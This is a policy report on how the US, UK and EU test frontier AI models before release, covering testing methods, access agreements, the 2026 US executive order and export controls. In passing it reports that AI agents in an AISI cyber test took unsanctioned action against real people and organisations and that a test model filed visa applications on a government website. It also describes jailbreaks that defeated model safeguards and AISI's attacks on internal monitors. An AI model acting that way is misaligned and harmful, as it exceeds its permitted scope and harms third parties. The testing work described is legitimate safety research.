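# How the EU and the UK Responded to US Pre-Release Testing of Frontier AI, and What Joint Testing Would Require

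## What pre-release testing is and which governments do it

Pre-release testing examines an AI model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before its developer offers it to the public or to customers. Governments mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers also test their own models, but outside testers have less stake in the result, and government testers can also use national security information.

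Four public bodies do most of the government pre-release testing in the US, Britain and the EU. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with developers, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does so by voluntary arrangement. The EU has the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. American companies build most frontier models, so the British and European bodies depend on those companies, and to some degree on the American government, for models to test before release.

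### What the testers do

Testers begin with a risk model, an account of the steps by which some ability could lead to harm. Skill at writing code might help someone attack critical infrastructure, for example, so the testers look for tasks that stand in for the attack without being dangerous themselves. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, covers misuse for chemical, biological and cyber attack, the ability to act autonomously, the strength of safeguards, and effects on people and society. CAISI has a narrower official remit, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives as "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body.)

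The cheapest tests are sets of questions. Another AI model usually marks the answers against a rubric written by human experts. DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI, has 600 questions on topics that have both beneficial and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it in 2026. The models got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. They usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

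Tests of cyber ability and autonomy need a more complex setup because the model has to act. The testers' software sends the model a task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes a command, and the software runs it inside a sealed virtual computer and adds the output to the next prompt. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a target system and find a hidden piece of text, so that scoring can be automatic.

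Red teaming and uplift studies use people to assess what automatic scoring misses. In red teaming, specialists try to draw out harmful help or get round the model's safeguards with "jailbreaks", inputs that make it answer requests it should refuse. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closest to measuring the risk itself, but they are too slow to run for every ability that worries testers.

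Every one of these methods depends on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools and computing effort to bring out a model's full ability. A clumsy prompt makes a capable model score poorly, so a low score is weak evidence that an ability is absent. When the American and British institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, their staff first ran the tests on a set of practice tasks, checked the results for avoidable failures, and adjusted the prompts and environments before running the full set. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then named, still expected real users to find techniques that the testers had missed. In 2026 AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the frontier seems to move.

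What testers can conclude depends on how much time they have. AISI's 2024 scheme had three tiers of testing. Automated tests cover many areas but give low confidence. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with manual elicitation and some expert probing take another week or two. Full red teaming, which may include an uplift study, can take several weeks. To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts the form of its report before it receives the model.

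The testers then give their findings to the developer, who can strengthen safeguards or change the release plan. The testers do not certify the model. AISI judged in 2024 that the science was not yet mature enough for that, and the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet warned against reading its results as an indication of whether the model was safe or fit for release.

### Levels of access

How much a tester learns depends on the access the developer gives. The most basic access is the interface customers use to send prompts and receive answers. Testers can use it to find out what an ordinary user could obtain and how well the safeguards resist attack. They can't measure the model's underlying ability well this way, because a refusal looks much the same whether or not the model could have done the task.

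Testing a version with safeguards reduced or removed addresses this problem. AISI asks for a "helpful only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, alongside the version meant for release. It also wants to be able to switch external safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model by training it further on examples from the field under test. Comparing the two versions' results indicates how much of the protection depends on safeguards that an attacker might defeat. In the United States, developers "frequently" supply such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's announcement of CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

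Internal documents and conversations with the developer's engineers also help outside testers. Testers can use the company's own test results to check whether they are drawing out the model's full abilities. If the company got a much higher score on a similar task, the outside test probably has a fault. Details of the planned safeguards help testers decide which attacks are worth trying.

The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A tester who holds them can run the model on government computers, fine-tune it without the company's tools and examine its internal activity as it runs. The company also cannot watch the test. If the company hosts the model instead, it might record the questions, which could compromise them for later use, and AISI has asked for guarantees against such logging. But anyone who steals the weights has the model, so a tester who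 holds them needs strong security. NIST's announcements of the first agreements in 2024 and of the 2026 agreements don't mention any transfer of weights.

### The four bodies

**CAISI** is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and answers to the commerce secretary. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations and works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. It cannot compel a developer to submit a model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rules out compulsory licensing. A bill to make reviews mandatory was still before Congress in November. CAISI's duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign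 governments, which makes it an awkward partner for a European regulator.

The centre is small for this role. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story carried by HeadTopics, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and says it has no permanent leader. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), from the same reporting, cites two unnamed former officials who say the centre's officials also answer informally to a White House office. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but its 2026 agreements with developers use the name CAISI.

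**AISI** is a research organisation inside the British government that answers to ministers. In mid-2026 it described itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It cannot require companies to provide their models, so its access depends on its relationships with them. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, so AISI did not have access to that model.

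**The AI Office** is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It is the only one of the four whose requests have legal force. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require developers to provide information and access, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that don't comply. The AI Office is mainly a regulator, whereas CAISI and AISI are testing bodies with no rules of their own to enforce.

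**ENISA** advises EU institutions and member states on cybersecurity, and a management board of national and Commission representatives oversees it. It tests AI models for their use in cyber attack and defence. It cannot require AI developers to provide their models, so it must obtain restricted models by agreement.

### From Bletchley to the new names

Government pre-release testing grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Leading companies agreed there to let governments test their models, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. The British institute moved faster and had begun pre-release testing by February 2024.

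The UK and US governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), presents its terms as statements of intent. The two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". They would also share information across the breadth of their work, in accordance with national laws and contracts. AISI's one-line description of the deal adds that the institutes would "share model access", which the official summary does not promise. The difference matters because a joint test on a public model does not require any company's permission.

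On 29 August 2024, the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it its own access to major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to advise the two companies on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with its British partner.

Two joint tests followed before the end of the year, and both went further than the memorandum's minimum, since neither model was yet public. They were joint only in that the institutes compared methods and interpretation; each ran its own tests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Americans used 40 public cyber challenges, of which the model solved 32.5 per cent, against 35 per cent for the best older model, a difference of one task. The institutes reported uncertainty as a standard error, the spread of the task scores divided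 by the square root of the number of tasks. If each task counts as solved or unsolved, the standard error is about seven percentage points, far larger than the gap between the models. The safeguard results were clearer. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that both institutes got past the version of the safeguards they tested, the Americans in most cases and the British routinely. Anthropic received the initial findings and released the model on 22 October.

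American and British testers got conflicting results when they tested OpenAI's o1 in December. The model solved 45 per cent of the American challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and o1 solved 36 per cent of the "apprentice"-level challenges, against 46 per cent for the best comparison model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* warns that small differences may be noise, and the tested version had faults in its use of tools that the testers had to work around. Still, a government that saw only the American results would have drawn a different conclusion from one that saw only AISI's. AISI published no biological findings for either model, so outsiders cannot compare the two countries' results in biology.

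Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. In June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute would become CAISI and called it "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts that CAISI kept testing, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. The two institutes also kept working together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

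### What "participation" can mean

Whether Britain or the EU takes part in American testing depends on what counts as taking part. Joining the US programme itself would mean becoming a party to CAISI's agreements or joining the officials who assess the models. The agreements are between a US agency and the companies, and the officials come from across the US government and sometimes work in classified settings. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements describes no role for foreign governments, and there is no public sign that the US has offered one to Britain or the EU.

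Britain has received models from American companies under a separate arrangement since AISI's early months. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as CAISI. The US government can still interfere with this access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American testers had seen them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It had reportedly reversed course by October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The EU gets this kind of access through the AI Act or by negotiating with each company.

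A government could also receive American test results without having access to the model. The 2024 memorandum offered Britain this arrangement, subject to laws and contracts, so a confidentiality term in a developer's agreement could prevent the US from sharing its findings. The memorandum made no such offer to the EU. The US and UK said only that they would work towards similar collaborations with other countries.

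Joint statements and shared forums require the least from participants. Britain and Germany issued a statement on AI safety and security in June 2026. The US, Britain and the EU were founding members of the international network of institutes that met in Seoul that summer to compare evaluation practice. Membership in the network does not give access to unreleased models or a right to see anyone's test results.

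There is no public record of Britain or the EU refusing an invitation to join American testing, so it is wrong to say that either declined to participate.

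## How the United States reviews models before release

The United States has two overlapping arrangements for testing models before release, both formally voluntary. CAISI tests models under agreements with individual developers. Since June 2026, there has also been a process under a presidential order. The order makes the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, responsible for deciding how capable at hacking a model must be to qualify for review. That month, before officials had finished designing the new process, the government twice restricted who could use a new American model.

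### CAISI's agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these agreements as full participation by the five major American frontier developers.

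CAISI tests models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and can also assess them afterwards. Specialists from other agencies who take part, sometimes in classified settings, give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

NIST describes the expected result as "voluntary product improvements", so a company that receives a worrying finding can still release the model. CAISI's position is also weak. Congress has never passed a law establishing it, and in April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

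White House officials told CAISI to take down the May announcement while they completed the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried.

### The executive order of 2 June

The order followed Anthropic's disclosure in April that a preview of its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials first considered a mandatory review. A later draft set a 90-day window for government access, but President Trump abandoned it in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The version he signed on 2 June is voluntary and sets a window of up to 30 days.

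The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a framework for working with developers. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) led the work. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, had only a consulting role.

A model that crosses the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House cyber office (ONCD), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. NIST is not on that list. The order's wording could mean that the director only sets the threshold, but the law firm Ropes & Gray and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*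 (2026), both read it as also giving the director the final decision on each model. The Federation objects that, under that reading, one official would both write and apply the standard, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors.

The threshold covers only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, which leaves biology and chemistry to CAISI's agreements. Thresholds in other laws depend on the amount of computing used in training. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives the figure as 10²⁶ operations in California, New York and Illinois. Under the EU's AI Act, 10²⁵ operations create a presumption of systemic risk. A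 developer can calculate its own training total, but because the order's threshold is secret, it has to ask the US government whether a model has crossed it, through a channel the order provides.

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". News reports often describe this period as a review before public release, but the partners get the model before the public does. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Developers could also give the government less than 30 days. Full red teaming can take several weeks, so even 30 days leaves little time to test a model again after the company has fixed a fault.

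Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. For example, a bank or a power company could use the model to find vulnerabilities in its own systems before attackers have a comparable model. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

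The last clause of the section bars officials from using the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But a later section of the order expressly preserves any powers officials have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone.

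The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

The legal basis was new and contestable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Three times between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised industry that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. One of the rules cited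 in the letter concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's fears a factual basis.

The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the organisations cleared to use the model were American and operated and defended critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department ended the controls on both models, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to detect and block the behaviour that the Amazon researchers had found.

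Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with an order that disclaims preclearance. Strictly speaking, the approval was part of the export-control case, and the voluntary framework did not yet exist. But the difference would have mattered little to a company planning its next release, because the government had taken a finished product off the market and allowed it back when officials were satisfied.

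### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

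OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a few partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It called the arrangement a short-term step, and Altman told employees this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. Officials later approved a wider release.

OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it received the request about two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic's models offline, and it knew the possible consequences of refusing. Fear was probably not its only reason for agreeing. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic directive, and had let officials preview the model's abilities.

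Anthropic and OpenAI had each given selected organisations early access to a powerful cyber model. In July, two unnamed sources told CNBC that the companies' lists of partners would now need explicit government approval through Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had just launched. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* concluded that the government had gained control over distribution without legislation. Two unnamed sources are not enough to establish that, but the June episodes make it plausible.

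### The August framework

Officials said they had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. On 4 August White House staff went through it with invited companies and told them it would stay private. The White House gave no reason. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and did not respond to questions for Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The executive order makes the cyber tests classified and does not require publication of the framework. The tests are kept secret for an obvious reason, since attackers and developers could both exploit a published version. It is less clear why the confidentiality rules or the choice of partners must also be secret.

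Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the document, so even the participating companies rely partly on memory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed.

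By their account, a covered model is closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. It must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework defines neither condition clearly. One source joked that the government was telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, expected the rules to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX.

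Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, has the most detail on the review. The government would store models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the safeguard tests more realistic because testers face the same safeguards as customers will. But it also means that testers find any serious fault when the company already has a launch date and little time to fix it.

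The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This is a large gap if the aim is to keep hacking tools away from criminals, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and the developer cannot recall the weights. CAISI and AISI tested the Chinese open model Kimi K3 in July, after it was already public.

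There are practical reasons for exempting open models. A voluntary American process gives Chinese developers no reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, and that restricting their use was a separate dispute over access and procurement. The administration also wants to support American open models, which companies such as Nvidia promote. But these reasons don't explain why an American developer of a powerful open model should skip a review that its closed competitors face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

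Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the loose structure at a security conference that week. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* quotes him as saying it would be "obsolete 48 hours" after going through the process. Yet industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged afterwards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Companies not involved in the discussions, however, might stay out of the review because they didn't know enough about it.

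### CAISI's smaller role

The new process weakened CAISI, which already did this work. In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Some in the administration resented this because they thought the order had given a new group the job CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers.

CAISI kept testing models, but its work had little effect on decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the shutdown, and that its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. The decision resulted from presidential advisers and business leaders competing for influence. Transformer also notes that the companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities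 found by AISI and none found by CAISI. These documents may understate CAISI's work, since companies could not publish classified findings.

The joint Kimi K3 assessment was published in July despite the halt to publication, but by November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

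### The security case and David Sacks's objection

The administration argues that models such as Mythos can find flaws in software faster than its owners can fix them. Early access lets the government and infrastructure operators use the same ability for defence. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate how flaws are found and patches distributed. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents the arrangement as a partnership with industry that will still rapidly release "the best and safest tech".

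David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the delays put the American lead at risk. After the GPT-5.6 request, he wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to say that the way to win the AI race was to be pro-innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he added in the post, which Axios quotes in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. When Kimi K3 came out in July and matched the leading American models on at least one benchmark, he warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules".

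The value of delaying a model's release depends largely on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Defenders benefit most from a head start while attackers lack a comparable tool. If open models trail by many months, a delay of a few weeks does little harm to American companies and gives hospitals and banks time to patch. Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those evaluations are right, holding back a closed American model keeps little from attackers, although defenders can still benefit from using it early. The finding also undermines the exemption for open models, which would then be the models most in need of testing.

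Many in the industry objected less to testing than to not knowing the rules. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Publishing the benchmark would make the rules clearer, but a classified test is harder to game. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that companies might game whatever tests the government sets.

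### The presidential task force and Congress

Concern about AI incidents led the White House to return to the subject in the autumn. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page, legally non-binding accord on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials that must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the overall approach as light regulation, and Trump called it corporate "self-policing".

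Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and so now also helps coordinate AI policy. At the first meeting, members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisory council and planned protocols for developers to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks. They did not discuss new laws or regulations, according to UA.News' *President Trump’s task force to commission report on AI risks*.

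The task force made its strongest demand in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. The Philadelphia police had also received a false report of a killing, according to *Incydent z AI* by the Polish broadcaster RMF24. The task force said that companies had a national security duty to report incidents and repair the damage, and that it would not tolerate late reports. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement included no penalties and no means of checking compliance. The August framework also lacked a process for public incident reports.

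In November the task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that fear of punishment would not stop companies from reporting them. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios discussed pre-release testing at the same meeting. Pre-release testing was still voluntary and based on the June order.

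Congress could change who does the testing. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The bill to make reviews mandatory was also pending in November, and some lawmakers have drafted legislation to give CAISI permanent standing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Companies would have a large say in its reviews.

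### The place of allied governments

The June order does not mention allies, and nothing in its text prevents a foreign government from becoming a "trusted partner". But the stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the organisations Anthropic described in June were all American. It was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify under the August framework when Axios asked about it. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

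Allies have no assured access to the results either. The order says officials may share their cyber assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it has no similar provision for other governments. Because the threshold is classified, the UK and the EU cannot work out for themselves which models the US considers covered. They could read CAISI's public reports while they were available. The intelligence agencies could share findings privately, but the order does not require them to.

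Ropes & Gray warns that giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency for secret evaluation could raise security and data concerns in the developer's home country. For European developers this concern is mostly hypothetical for now, since Ramkumar's sources describe the framework as applying to closed American models.

The June export directive treated allies and adversaries alike. It counted both British testers and Chinese companies as foreign persons, and EU bodies lost access too. In September the White House briefly tried to give American testers priority over British ones. The 30-day window gives access only to the federal government, so an allied institute that tests a covered model during that period must get it directly from the developer.

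## How Britain gets access to models, lost some of it and regained it

AISI's voluntary access to models faltered in September 2026. Anthropic launched a major model without a British test, and then news broke of the White House's request to withhold new models. British ministers secured a reversal in October by persuasion, but they gained no legal right to see a model.

### What each side gets from the voluntary agreements

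The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of progress had surprised even the company heads. AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaborations. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft agreement covers research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations.

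Developers gain knowledge they lack by testing their models with government institutes. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that bodies such as AISI and CAISI hold. A software company that knows whether its model writes good code is less likely to know which answers would save a weapons programme a year of work.

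Developers also get a chance to fix faults before criminals find them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique for generating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems, and in July it reported on its attacks against AI companies' internal monitors.

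The British government has spent heavily to make the institute worth working with. AISI received £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) explains that AISI can pay technical experts double the normal civil service salary because it counts the cost as research spending. Many still took a pay cut to join. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

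Working with AISI has drawbacks for a developer too, because the institute publishes unflattering results. In August it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute's testers give models open internet access and switch off some safety filters. The agents ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the test was AISI's own, and the institute later tightened the security of its test environment. A developer could reasonably ask how safe its most dangerous model would be in that environment. Anthropic has not publicly given this or any other reason for what happened in September.

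### The Mythos Preview test

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates what Britain gets from access. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mostly American companies that run critical technology. AISI had its own copy to test and published results within six days.

The testers gave Mythos Preview two kinds of task. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. The harder task was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from the first foothold to control of the whole network. An attacker who is good at each step can still fail, since an early mistake may block everything after it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate.

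The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the model's performance against a company watching for intruders therefore remains unknown. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already moving fast.

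Two days after AISI published, the government wrote an open letter to British business leaders about the heightened risk and how to respond to it. Farrell observes that few governments have moved so quickly on a frontier AI development. Without AISI's access to the model, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of its own product.

That result was soon out of date. In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that simulation before. The commentator Zvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, took this to mean that developers keep improving their models out of public view. If so, testing a model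 once before launch is not enough, and AISI needs developers to keep giving it access to newer versions.

### Mythos 5.1 launches without a British test

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the group Anthropic formed around the original Mythos. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper found that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

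British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a concern that only Washington would review frontier models. But that same week Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, so it was not rejecting all outside scrutiny.

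The government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release "only last week". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the withheld model with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the Commons.

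The Commons Business and Trade Committee also complained about how AISI had treated it. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute and received no definite answer for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. On 7 September the committee's chair, Byrne, told AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

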